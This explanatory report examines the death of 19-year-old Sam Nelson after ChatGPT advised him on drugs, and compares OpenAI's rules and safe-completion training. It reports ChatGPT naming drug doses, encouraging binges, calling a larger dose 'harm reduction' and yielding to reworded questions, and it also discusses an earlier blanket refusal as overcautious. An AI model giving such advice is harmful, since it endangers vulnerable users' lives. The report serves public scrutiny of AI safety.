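# Should chatbots refuse drug-dosing questions or give harm-reduction information? The debate after Sam Nelson's death

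## How Sam Nelson died and what ChatGPT told him

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student at the University of California, Merced, died at his family's home in San Jose on 31 May 2025 after taking alcohol, the anti-anxiety drug Xanax and kratom. Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) describes kratom as a herbal product with opioid-like effects. For 18 months, Nelson had been asking OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, how much of various drugs to take, which ones he could combine and how to handle the side effects. SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) was the first public account of his death and drew on conversation logs provided by his mother, Leila Turner-Scott. She and his stepfather, Angus Scott, sued OpenAI in May 2026.

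Every company running a general chatbot has to decide what the chatbot should do when someone asks how much of a drug to take. It can refuse, or it can give information that makes the drug use less likely to kill, along with firm warnings. ChatGPT flatly refused Nelson in 2023 and gave him a warning and a dose in 2025, so his case alone doesn't settle which approach is better.

*Harm reduction* is a public health approach that tries to lower the damage drug use does without making abstinence a condition of help. Needle exchanges, for example, give clean needles to people who inject drugs, whether or not those people intend to stop. In conversation, harm reduction includes telling a person which drug mixtures can kill, what an overdose looks like and when to call an ambulance. A *dosing question* is a question about how much of a drug to take, alone or with other drugs. A *refusal* means declining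 to answer, with or without a referral to a doctor, a helpline or an emergency service.

### From the first refusal to the clinic

On 19 November 2023 Nelson, then 18, asked ChatGPT how many grams of kratom it would take to produce "a strong high". He explained that he was asking because he was afraid of overdosing by mistake and had found little about it online. His question was about both dosing and safety, and such questions are common enough to be a problem for any rule that treats the two separately.

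ChatGPT answered four seconds later that it could not "provide information or guidance on using substances" and directed him to a health care professional. Eleven seconds after that, Nelson wrote "Hopefully I don't overdose then" and closed the browser tab. The refusal gave him neither a dose nor any other information he might have used that evening, such as which drugs never to combine with kratom. It is unclear from the log whether he would have listened, or where he looked next.

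ChatGPT kept refusing for some months. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade site that examined the parents' 57-page complaint in detail, described a screenshot from 9 April 2024 in which ChatGPT still declined to discuss recreational drugs. OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model Nelson was using when he died, on 13 May 2024. His parents say ChatGPT's answers changed with that release, but SFGATE wrote that it wasn't clear what had broken down.

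By his mother's account, Nelson was easy-going, had many friends, loved video games and got good grades. The logs also show anxiety, depression and heavy drug use to cope with them. He used ChatGPT for many things, including homework, computer trouble, religion and an argument with a friend. According to the complaint, his messages rose from a few dozen a month in early 2023 to about 1,400 a month in the period before his death. Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026) recounts from the complaint that when his mother questioned whether the chatbot was always reliable, he replied that it had access to everything on the internet and so "had to be right".

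Over this period ChatGPT's replies became specific and then encouraging. It told Nelson doses for illegal drugs and helped him plan further binges. In December 2024 it listed the pros and cons of using one drug to come down from another. It also suggested music to go with his drug use and replied affectionately when he was affectionate. ChatGPT can store notes about a user and draw on them in later conversations. By June 2024 those notes covered his drug problem, but ChatGPT continued to give him advice on using drugs. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told a 19-Year-Old How to Mix Drugs* (2026) quoted one note that recorded "a major substance abuse and polysubstance abuse problem" (polysubstance meaning several drugs at once).

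When Nelson said he might take much more cough syrup the next time he used it to hallucinate, ChatGPT praised his "good harm reduction instincts". This was the opposite of harm reduction by any public health definition, since the reply endorsed a bigger dose of a drug he was taking for its effects. Much of the advice Nelson received was harm reduction in name only, which complicates citing his logs as a trial of the approach.

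Nelson sometimes pushed ChatGPT for answers by rewording his questions or demanding that it answer directly. ChatGPT still began with stern, correct warnings in February 2025 and again on 17 May 2025, but it became more permissive as the conversation went on.

That May he told his mother about his drug and alcohol use. On Friday 30 May they went to a Kaiser Permanente clinic, where he had a health screening and got a phone number for booking a psychiatrist. They had a plan to continue his care. So a few hours before his last conversation with ChatGPT, Nelson already had the route to professional care that a refusal usually offers, but it was not much help with his nausea after midnight.

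### The last conversation

Nelson stayed up late that Friday playing video games. On 31 May he began a conversation with ChatGPT by asking about taking and dosing 7-OH, a drug related to kratom. He then said he had taken 15 grams of kratom, an amount that the chatbot acknowledged was excessive, according to the complaint. At 12:21 a.m. he asked whether Xanax "in small amounts" could relieve his nausea from the kratom.

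SFGATE quoted or paraphrased these parts of the reply:

- A warning that the combination was dangerous.
- A condition: he should take Xanax only if "you haven't taken other depressants like alcohol".
- A reason to take it, which was that Xanax could calm his body and "smooth out the tail end of the high".
- A dose of 0.25 to 0.5 mg of Xanax, only if the symptoms felt intense or he was anxious, along with advice to sip cold lemon water and lie propped up. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he would never recommend any dose of another depressant to someone using kratom.
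- An offer to "troubleshoot further" if he still felt sick after an hour, with a "Benadryl combo" among the suggested topics. Benadryl is an allergy medicine that causes drowsiness.

The toxicology report put Nelson's blood alcohol content at 0.125, about one and a half times California's 0.08 limit for most drivers. Under ChatGPT's advice, he should not have taken any Xanax after drinking, and SFGATE wrote that he did not follow that advice.

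That is true, but the reply was still flawed. ChatGPT stated the condition about alcohol, but nothing in SFGATE's account suggests that it asked whether Nelson met it. Smolin made a similar complaint about AI in general, saying that it doesn't ask the follow-up questions safe medical advice requires. The condition also implied that someone who hadn't drunk alcohol could acceptably take Xanax on top of a large amount of kratom, which Smolin, a toxicologist, would never advise.

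Futurism's *Not a Doctor*, following the complaint, reported that ChatGPT called the mixture risky but never told Nelson it could be deadly or encouraged him to get medical attention.

At about 1:45 that afternoon, Turner-Scott went to Nelson's room to ask whether he wanted anything from the shop. He wasn't breathing, and his lips were blue. She pounded on his chest to try to restart his heart while his stepfather called 911. About half an hour after the ambulance came, a paramedic told her there was nothing more the crew could do.

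The toxicology report arrived a couple of weeks later. It attributed the death to a combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, which had likely depressed Nelson's central nervous system until he asphyxiated. The following week, Turner-Scott opened Nelson's computer to look for his friends' contact details and saw the ChatGPT conversation.

### Why the combination can stop a person's breathing

Alcohol and Xanax are *central nervous system depressants*, and so is kratom in large amounts. Depressants slow brain activity and can stop breathing when taken in excess or combined. Mixing them is dangerous partly because they don't all work in the same way.

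Kratom comes from the leaves of a Southeast Asian tree. It tends to act as a stimulant in small amounts and as a depressant in large ones, which helps explain why ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death* called it a supplement sold as an energy booster while other outlets compared it to an opioid. At the amount Nelson reported, the depressant effects presumably mattered more.

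Kratom leaf contains a little 7-OH (7-hydroxymitragynine), which manufacturers also sell in concentrated form. SFGATE described its effects as much stronger than kratom's. Someone who confuses the two can badly misjudge how much opioid-like drug is in their body.

Xanax is a brand name for alprazolam, one of the benzodiazepines, a family of sedatives that doctors prescribe for anxiety and panic. Benzodiazepines and alcohol both strengthen the effect of GABA, the main chemical signal that quiets nerve cells in the brain.

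Breathing is normally automatic. Nerve cells in the brainstem set the rhythm, and when carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, they trigger deeper and faster breaths. Opioid-like drugs weaken that response. Alcohol and benzodiazepines add sedation, relax the muscles that hold the throat open, and make it harder for a sleeping person to wake when short of air. When someone has taken all three, they breathe too little, the brainstem fails to correct it, and the discomfort doesn't wake them. Oxygen falls, the lips turn blue, and eventually the heart stops.

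So nobody can judge the risk of the mixture by looking at each drug separately. An amount of Xanax that someone has taken many times without trouble may be too much on top of kratom and several drinks. Past survival is a poor guide for the same reason. Nelson had survived combining kratom and Xanax two weeks earlier, which may well have made the mixture look safer to him than it was.

The remedy itself also seems perverse, because nausea after a large amount of kratom may be a sign that the person has taken too much. Xanax might have eased the nausea, but it would not have removed the kratom, and it would have added a second depressant. Benadryl would have added to the sedation.

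### Where the accounts conflict

The most important disagreement is over whether ChatGPT warned Nelson. In Tech Justice Law's press release, *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, Matthew Bergman argued that ChatGPT recommended the drugs without "even the most basic warning that the mix could be fatal". Bergman founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, one of the groups representing the parents.

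Some of the coverage went further. ABA Journal wrote that ChatGPT had allegedly prescribed the combination "without warning of risk". 3 News Now reported an alleged failure to warn that the combination could be dangerous or potentially fatal. CBS News reported in *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT* that the parents allege ChatGPT advised their son the combination was safe. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported in September that Turner-Scott repeated this to the US Congress.

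SFGATE's account of the log includes at least one warning, and Gizmodo, working from the complaint, reported that ChatGPT warned Nelson about mixing benzodiazepines with sedatives or opioids. Both reports contradict the claim that there was no warning at all. Bergman's wording is narrower and holds up if one looks only at the 12:21 reply, because the published excerpts of that reply warn of danger but don't mention death.

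According to PPC Land, ChatGPT had written earlier in the same conversation that mixing sedatives and benzodiazepines to reach a drowsy, "nodding" state is "how people stop breathing", which is effectively a warning of death. The parents' lawyers cite this as proof that ChatGPT contradicted itself within one conversation, and they seem to be right. It is probably fairest to say that Nelson got a blunt general warning, then a milder one about his particular mixture, and then a dose.

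ChatGPT warned Nelson about the danger, then suggested an amount in the same reply. Adding another line of caution would not obviously have changed what he took away from it, so making chatbots warn people is not an obvious remedy.

Accounts of the Benadryl suggestion also differ. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reported the allegation that ChatGPT said Nelson could add Benadryl to get the effect he wanted, and Tech Justice Law describes advice to take either Benadryl or Xanax alongside a high dose of kratom. SFGATE quotes only the closing offer to discuss Benadryl if the nausea persisted, which is much weaker than a recommendation to take it. Both versions could be accurate, since SFGATE quoted parts of the conversation and the lawyers mention other details that its article lacks, such as advice to go to a dark, quiet room.

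Tech Justice Law also calls the Xanax advice an "unprompted and lethal dosage recommendation". "Unprompted" is partly right, because Nelson brought up Xanax himself but didn't ask for a dose in the question SFGATE quotes. SFGATE's account of the toxicology doesn't support "lethal", because it gives a level for alcohol but none for Xanax or kratom. Readers can't tell whether Nelson took the amount of Xanax ChatGPT named or several times as much.

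Smaller discrepancies:

- **The amount of kratom.** SFGATE has 15 grams and PPC Land has 15 milligrams, a thousandfold difference. Nelson's first question and other parts of the complaint measure kratom in grams, so milligrams is probably a slip. (Milligrams would be a more natural unit for concentrated 7-OH, but neither outlet suggests that this is what he meant.)
- **The blurred vision.** SFGATE places it in the conversation that began on 17 May, after which he recovered. PPC Land, summarising the complaint, places blurred vision and hiccups on the last day. If PPC Land has the date right, ChatGPT missed signs that he was in immediate danger, which is what the lawyers allege. He may of course have had the symptom twice.
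- **When the drug questions started.** PPC Land gives January 2024, but is describing questions about combining substances. SFGATE's exchange of November 2023 concerned kratom alone, so the two dates can both stand.
- **His year at college.** PPC Land has him finishing his first year and SFGATE his second, while Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* calls him a junior, a third-year student. Nothing hangs on this, except as a caution about how carefully the coverage handled details.

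### What the logs cannot establish about the cause

The chat log doesn't show what Nelson swallowed, how much, or in what order. Nobody can tell from the 12:21 exchange whether he took Xanax because of the reply, had already decided to take it, or had taken some before he asked. Futurism and IBTimes UK, following the complaint, report that he drank before asking, but he could have kept drinking afterwards. His mother opened the door more than thirteen hours after he asked the question.

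Nelson may also have taken 7-OH. SFGATE raised the possibility because the conversation opened with that subject, but did not report that toxicology confirmed it. If he did take it, the opioid-like part of the mixture was stronger than "15 grams of kratom" suggests, and any answer that took his figure at face value would have underestimated the danger. The Xanax would then have contributed somewhat less to his death. That would hardly excuse the advice, because he had asked about 7-OH in the same conversation.

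His parents make the strongest causal claim. Engadget quotes their allegation that he died following the "exact medical advice GPT-4o had provided and approved". The word "exact" is doubtful because the advice included a condition about alcohol that ruled out Xanax for him. But SFGATE's statement that he did not follow the advice is also too simple if, as seems likely, he took Xanax for the purpose ChatGPT had endorsed and ignored or forgot that condition. Someone who has been drinking and has taken a large amount of a sedating drug is less able to check conditions.

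The logs don't show what Nelson would have done after a different reply. He had Xanax within reach, he had combined it with kratom before, and a refusal in 2023 had not ended his interest in drugs, so he might have taken it anyway. He might also have stopped if ChatGPT had asked about alcohol and, on hearing the answer, told him not to take the pill and to wake someone in the house.

Turner-Scott's own account to SFGATE is more measured than some later claims. She accepts that taking the drugs was her son's choice, and believes ChatGPT contributed heavily to his death by encouraging him and giving him a false sense of security. Her claim concerns 18 months of conversation more than any single reply, and the logs support it better than they support any precise account of his last night. Nelson asked many questions to try to avoid an overdose, and in a good number of its answers ChatGPT told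 him he was managing the risk well.

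## What OpenAI's written rules say about drug questions

SFGATE wrote that OpenAI's rules should have made ChatGPT's answers to Nelson impossible. OpenAI publishes two sets of rules. The *usage policies* are terms for customers and list what people may not do with OpenAI's products. The *Model Spec* describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, including when they should refuse. Neither has a section on drugs, so the right answer to a question like Nelson's depends on several general rules, which sometimes conflict.

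### Rules for users

OpenAI's *Usage policies* of October 2025 barred people from using its services for "illicit activities, goods, or services", which presumably covers asking ChatGPT how much cocaine to take. The policies also barred "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved.

The licence clause is stranger, because when people ask about their own bodies, ChatGPT gives the advice but the policy binds the person asking. Some social media users read the clause as a ban on health answers, and OpenAI responded that ChatGPT's behaviour "remains unchanged", according to Roth in *No, ChatGPT hasn’t added a ban on giving legal and health advice*. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* treated the clause as a way to move liability from the company to its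 users, which seems the more natural reading.

An earlier version of OpenAI's usage policies, dated 29 January 2025, applied in Nelson's last months. According to the changelog in *Usage policies* (2026), that revision clarified prohibitions under applicable laws.

The current version took effect on 20 November 2026. It keeps the ban on illicit activities word for word, but the licence clause now covers only "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to others, so it no longer applies to someone asking about their own dose. The clause also drops the phrase "such as legal or medical advice". OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), which summarises the revisions, does not mention this change to the clause.

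People who break the policies can lose access to OpenAI's systems. If OpenAI had enforced the policies against Nelson, it would have suspended his account, which would have stopped the advice without giving him any safety information. Instructions on what a model should write when someone asks about drugs are in the Model Spec, not in the policies.

### Rules for the model

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024, the same month it released GPT-4o. ChatGPT's flat refusal in November 2023 came before there was a public Spec. OpenAI published two more versions in February and April 2025, which applied during Nelson's last months.

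Every rule in the Spec has a level of authority, and higher-level rules override lower-level ones. OpenAI renamed the top level from "platform" to "root" in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Neither users nor app developers can override a root-level rule. Users also can't override a developer-level default, but they can override a user-level default by explicitly asking for something else.

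The quotations below come from the 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which appeared five months after Nelson died. The main rules are older. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's long review of the February version, lists rules on illicit behaviour, imminent harm and regulated advice.

Under a rule titled "Don't provide information hazards", the model should not give detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit or could harm people. This clearly rules out a plan for a night of drug-taking with amounts and times. It doesn't rule out explaining why opioids and sedatives together can stop a person's breathing, because the explanation gives no steps to follow. A single number in reply to "how much?" is harder to classify, because it isn't very detailed but the user can act on it directly.

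Under a separate root-level rule, the model should refuse to help once a user indicates illicit intent, "even if it would have provided the same information in a different ...". OpenAI reasons that helping would implicitly endorse the behaviour. In OpenAI's example, the model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who merely asks, but not for someone who says they are building one. The model may still give neutral facts about the possible consequences of an illicit act, or suggest alternatives and resources, as long as it doesn't shame the user. This is a large exception for drug questions, since "possible consequences" would seem to include an overdose.

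When the user's intent is unclear, the model should assume the best and comply unless another rule forbids it. It should never ask users to clarify their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. ChatGPT apparently didn't ask Nelson whether he had been drinking. This rule doesn't excuse that, because the question is about danger, not his intentions. Elsewhere in the Spec, OpenAI tells the model to ask clarifying questions where appropriate.

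The rule on imminent harm, also at root level, probably matters most for dosing. Under it, the model should "proactively try to prevent imminent real-world harm" and avoid advice that could cause immediate physical harm if it turned out to be wrong. The rule doesn't depend on the law or the user's motives. A chatbot usually doesn't know the person's tolerance, what else they have taken or how strong the product is, so almost any recreational dose it names could break the rule.

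OpenAI wants the model to admit its lack of expertise in such cases, suggest precautions and stick to generic advice that is common knowledge or good practice. In its examples, OpenAI counts a recommendation to consult professional guidance as compliant for a first-time chainsaw user, but counts a similar referral as a violation when someone asks about their grip on a kitchen knife, because it "Refuses to be helpful". The difference is presumably how much harm a mistake could cause, in which case a question about mixing sedatives belongs in the same category as the chainsaw question.

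The rule on regulated advice is a developer-level default. On medical, legal and financial matters, the model should give people information "without providing definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional". It should also add a short disclaimer or suggest seeing a professional. In OpenAI's example, a user gets dizzy when standing up, and the model may explain the likely cause, other possible causes and when to see a doctor, but may not just give a diagnosis. By analogy, it could explain how Xanax interacts with other sedatives but not tell someone how much to take.

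A user-level default on mental health also tells the model to avoid "normalizing harmful behavior" and "recommending specific treatments or medication". The model should never "change or quit the conversation", which rules out a curt refusal to someone who is anxious or depressed. Judging by his logs, Nelson was both anxious and depressed.

The strongest support for harm reduction is in the document's overview, where OpenAI commits to "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information" for ChatGPT and its other consumer products. But OpenAI wrote the overview mainly for human readers, and the direct instructions to the model come after it. So the commitment to inform people has no level of authority, while the instruction to refuse illicit requests has the highest.

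### Three questions

To compare the rules, suppose one person asks how much kratom to take, another asks whether they can drink while taking a prescribed sedative, and a third says a friend has taken something and won't wake up.

| Rule | Kratom dose | Prescribed sedative and alcohol | Friend who won't wake up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detailed steps for illicit or harmful activity | Probably bars a number | Allows a warning | Doesn't apply |
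| Refuse when the user states illicit intent | Doesn't apply where kratom is legal | Doesn't apply to a patient | Doesn't apply, whatever the friend took |
| Assume good intentions if unclear | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Prevent imminent harm and avoid advice that is dangerous if wrong | General precautions, no dose | Advise against mixing, name no "safe" amount | Urge an emergency call at once |
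| Inform without giving regulated advice | Explain effects and risks | Explain the interaction, suggest a doctor or pharmacist | Keep any disclaimer brief |

The rules agree most about the sedative. Under all of them, the model may clearly warn against mixing it with alcohol but may not say how many drinks would be all right. If the person adds that the pills came from a dealer, the rule on illicit behaviour applies and the model should refuse to help the person take them. It could still give the warning by stating the consequences of mixing them with alcohol as fact.

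Two of OpenAI's rules conflict when a user asks how much kratom to take for a strong high. Kratom was legal in most US states in 2025, and wanting a strong high from a legal product isn't an illicit intention, so the presumption of good intentions favours an answer. The rule on physical harm counts against giving a specific dose. The model should therefore answer without the dose, because the presumption gives way when another rule forbids compliance. It could explain that products vary in strength, that combining kratom with other depressants is dangerous, and which symptoms call for an ambulance.

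By that standard, ChatGPT's refusal in November 2023 was too strict, since it withheld all information and not just the dose. The rules also don't make clear whether repeating the serving size on a packet counts as advice, or what "best given by a licensed professional" means for a product that doctors don't normally prescribe.

Every consideration supports helping in the third case, at least by telling the user to call an ambulance. Helping someone survive drug use doesn't facilitate it, even if the drug was illegal. It is less clear what else the model should say. Harm-reduction services teach people to give naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, and to lay an unconscious person on their side if they are breathing. These steps are good practice, which the rule allows, but a rescuer can get them wrong.

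OpenAI's closest example involves a gas leak, where the approved reply suggests leaving, perhaps ventilating the area and calling for help. The reply OpenAI marks as a violation confidently lists specific steps, such as unplugging the stove and turning off the main valve. A model that copied this example too literally might withhold useful first aid. On a sensible reading, it could still give the standard steps while the ambulance is on its way.

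The rules give less help when the user doesn't realise there is an emergency. Nelson asked about nausea, not about an overdose. For live video, OpenAI tells the model to wait for "sufficient signal that danger is imminent" before interrupting, and gives the example of a pan on a stove. That rule has no equivalent example for a text conversation in which someone mentions a large amount of one drug and asks about adding another. In Nelson's case, ChatGPT had recognised the amount as excessive, so the signal was probably sufficient.

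The model should also "default to inaction" when two root-level principles conflict. Two such principles could conflict if someone who has taken an illegal opioid and intends to take more tonight asks how to avoid dying. Preventing imminent harm favours advising them on how to take it more safely, but the rule on illicit behaviour favours refusing to help them take it. Inaction in a chat presumably means refusing to answer. That default is reasonable for software that might otherwise delete the wrong files, but doing nothing isn't safe for a person who has already taken the drug. Neither rule includes an example about drugs, so it's hard to know whether OpenAI intended this result.

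### Should the answers have been impossible?

SFGATE has good grounds for saying that ChatGPT broke OpenAI's rules during much of the 18 months. Giving doses for illegal drugs and helping to plan binges conflict with the rule on illicit behaviour, and the more detailed plans also conflict with the rule on actionable steps. ChatGPT's encouragement is a separate breach, because OpenAI forbids the model to promote illicit behaviour as well as to assist with it. Cough syrup is legal, so the problem with praising a plan to take more of it is physical danger.

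The last conversation is harder to judge because the rule on illicit behaviour would not clearly have required a refusal. A model could have treated Nelson's question as a medical one about nausea, with no illicit intent. Kratom was legal in much of the country, and in the question SFGATE quotes, he didn't say where the Xanax came from. He was two years too young to buy alcohol in California, but the advice was to take Xanax only if he hadn't been drinking.

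The other rules did cover the reply. Naming a dose of a second depressant for someone who has already taken too much of the first could cause immediate harm if the advice is wrong, and it is the kind of definitive medical advice OpenAI reserves for professionals. The condition about alcohol doesn't make the reply acceptable, since a toxicologist objected to any dose on top of the kratom. If the complaint is right that ChatGPT never encouraged Nelson to get medical attention, ChatGPT also failed in its duty to try to prevent imminent harm.

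A reply that breaks all of these rules is still possible, because OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec, and training only makes some replies more likely and others less likely. In the February version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". It also gave "incorrect medication dosages" as an example of the mistakes a model might make in carrying out a task it had understood.

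OpenAI had anticipated some of the ways Nelson's conversations went wrong. Under the same February version, a model should consider the user's history when interpreting a request, which would include the stored notes about Nelson's drug problem. It should also not let users' arguments or its own earlier messages change how it interprets the higher-level rules. ChatGPT did not follow that instruction. If it had, Nelson's rewording and demands for direct answers would not have worked.

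*SpecEval* (2025), an independent audit of 16 models from six companies, tested how well each model followed its developer's published principles. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, but it scored lower on the statement about regulated advice. OpenAI's models tended to do better on the statements about avoiding judgmental refusals. Nelson used a different model, and regulated advice covers far more than drugs, so these results can't explain his case. They are consistent with models learning to be forthcoming more reliably than they learn to stop short of advice.

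OpenAI was openly trying to reduce unnecessary refusals at the time. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, its post announcing the February version, said that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion" if the model isn't causing significant harm. That permission covered conversations about drug risks but not dangerous dosing advice. The rules therefore did not ban all discussion of drugs, though SFGATE's account could be read that way.

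### What has changed since

OpenAI revised the Spec several times after Nelson's death. In September 2025, it replaced its guidance on how to refuse with "safe completion", which means giving the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* had introduced this approach a month earlier. The changes most relevant to drugs came later.

In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI lists "substance misuse" and efforts to conceal harm among the things the model should refuse to take part in with teenagers. This is much more explicit than the general rules. The teen principles wouldn't have applied to Nelson, who was already 18 when he first asked about kratom. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which could matter when someone asks about a drug remedy that is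 itself dangerous.

The current Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI said in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around underlying values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The release note, as reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, doesn't mention drugs.

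Two of the changes could still affect drug answers. A new subsection called "consider context carefully" covers how the model should use conversations and stored memories to understand a user's intentions and preferences. For someone like Nelson, a memory of heavy drug use might lead the model to warn more firmly, to infer illicit intent and refuse, or to conclude that the user likes direct answers.

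The other change is to the purpose of root-level rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found that OpenAI now puts less emphasis in these rules on preventing physical harm and more on privacy and breaking the law. Mowshowitz thought the change was bad but left most of the key elements in place. The shift is unhelpful for drug questions, because legality is a poor guide to what will stop someone's breathing. The red-line principles, which include the commitment on safety-critical information, are unchanged. Overall, Mowshowitz judged the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the three questions above would probably get much the same answers today.

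### Refusal, harm reduction or neither

OpenAI's rules fall between a policy of refusal and harm reduction. The closest description is *targeted refusal*, in which a model withholds the most dangerous answers, such as a dose for a hazardous combination, but still gives safety information. The rules allow warnings, explanations of drug interactions and emergency advice, and in several places OpenAI treats an unhelpful refusal as a mistake.

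But under OpenAI's rule on illicit behaviour, a user who admits that their pills are illegal is entitled to less help than one who leaves this out. No harm-reduction service would choose that distinction. Pills from a dealer may be counterfeit and contain something much stronger, so the user who admits it may well be in more danger. A drug worker would want to know where the pills came from to give better advice. Someone who learns that ChatGPT refuses when told the pills are illegal has a reason not to mention it next time.

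The underlying disagreement is over whether helping someone implies approval of what they are doing. OpenAI says it refuses because help would implicitly endorse the illicit act, even when the information is harmless enough to give to someone else. Harm reduction is based on the view that one can tell people how to avoid dying from something without approving of it. This disagreement doesn't affect the rule on imminent harm, which depends only on what could happen to the person. If ChatGPT had applied that rule consistently, it would have withheld the dose from Nelson, asked what else he had taken and urged him to get medical help.

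## What OpenAI changed after the death and after the publicity

OpenAI's rules already discouraged ChatGPT from giving the dose it gave Nelson, so it isn't clear that a lack of rules was the problem. Since his death, OpenAI has changed how it trains models to answer risky questions, retired the model he was using and added protections for teenagers. It has not announced any change specifically about drug questions from adults or publicly said that it made any change because of him.

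The timing of OpenAI's changes is poor evidence of why it made them. Its 2025 changes could not have been a response to publicity about the case, which began in January 2026. OpenAI also had other reasons to act. SFGATE counted seven lawsuits filed on one day in November 2025, all alleging that ChatGPT had responded terribly to vulnerable people.

| Date | Change | Would it have applied to Nelson? | Did OpenAI link it to his death? |
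|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5, trained with safe completions | Yes, if he had used GPT-5 | No |
| September 2025 | Moving some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model | Only if ChatGPT detected distress | No |
| September 2025 | Parental controls | No, he was an adult | No |
| December 2025 | Teen principles in the Model Spec | No | No |
| *January 2026* | *SFGATE reports the case* | | |
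| January 2026 | ChatGPT Health | Only if he had signed up | No |
| January 2026 | Age prediction, announced the previous September | Only if it had mistaken him for a minor | No |
| February 2026 | Retirement of GPT-4o | Yes | Mentioned it when asked about the case, but not as a response |
| By May 2026 | Trusted Contact | Only if he had set it up | No |

### How safe completions work

About ten weeks after Nelson died, OpenAI made the change most relevant to dosing questions. It had traditionally trained ChatGPT's models to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either comply fully or refuse outright. In its August 2025 paper, OpenAI showed the weakness of this approach with a question about igniting a firework compound. Its model o3 answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused a slightly blunter version that asked for the same information.

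Nelson also got different answers by rewording his questions. The paper describes the same kind of failure, but GPT-4o wasn't one of the models in it, so this is only a parallel.

OpenAI's alternative, safe completion, moves the focus from the user's apparent intentions to the content of the reply. The training has two stages.

In the first, OpenAI gives a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers) a risky question together with the written safety policy for that topic. The model chooses one of three kinds of reply:

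- A direct answer, if the question is harmless.
- A safe completion, which gives general guidance and leaves out operational detail, if the policy restricts the topic without banning it.
- A refusal with a short reason and some constructive alternatives, if even a partial answer would be unsafe.

A second model discards unsafe examples. OpenAI then trains the model on the remaining examples with the policy text removed from the question, so that the model learns to apply the policy when the text is not provided.

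The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation of the policy has a safety score of 0, full compliance has 1, and borderline answers fall in between. The reward is the product of the two:

*r* = *h* × *s*

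An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering something safer. Suppose someone who has taken a lot of kratom asks how much Xanax to add. With invented numbers:

- A reply that names a dose might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0.
- "I can't help with that" might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1.
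- A reply that withholds the dose, explains that the two drugs together can stop a person's breathing, and asks about alcohol might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6.

Refusal training rewards a model for correctly refusing, so the curt reply would have scored well. That reply scores badly under the new scheme, where the best strategy looks much like targeted refusal.

Safe completions only work if the safety score is right, and that score depends on OpenAI's policy for the topic. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit wrongdoing for this approach, and the test is now whether a reply would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". Step-by-step guidance and troubleshooting count against a reply, while general overviews are acceptable. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may broadly describe the methods car thieves commonly use.

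Nelson's last question fits this policy less well. Taking Xanax for nausea isn't much like stealing a car, and a grader looking for wrongdoing might not object to an answer that names a dose. That answer would then score higher, since a number is the most direct reply to "how much?" Even a borderline safety score could be enough. With 0.7 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, the answer would earn 0.63 and narrowly beat the careful reply. So safe completions could produce either good harm-reduction advice or a more polite version of the answer Nelson got, depending on whether the policy treats danger to the user as seriously as crime.

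### What the tests showed

OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. More than half concerned illicit wrongdoing, and the rest covered erotic content, hate speech and private information. OpenAI compared two pairs of models. The first pair was intended to differ only in safety training. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways.

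The most relevant results are for *dual-use* questions, whose answers can be used harmlessly or harmfully. Most dosing questions are arguably dual-use, since the same information could help someone avoid an overdose or plan a binge. An automated grader found GPT-5 Thinking's answers to dual-use questions safe 9 percentage points more often than o3's. Safety on these questions also improved in the controlled pair, and helpfulness rose slightly.

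Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale in the controlled comparison. A bare refusal scores 1, and an answer that gives safety education without doing the task scores 2. In the same comparison, there were slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though OpenAI thinks these extra failures were probably less severe.

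OpenAI then asked outside reviewers to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing them its policy. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained one 30% of the time; the rest were ties. They also rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers as safe, against 85% of o3's.

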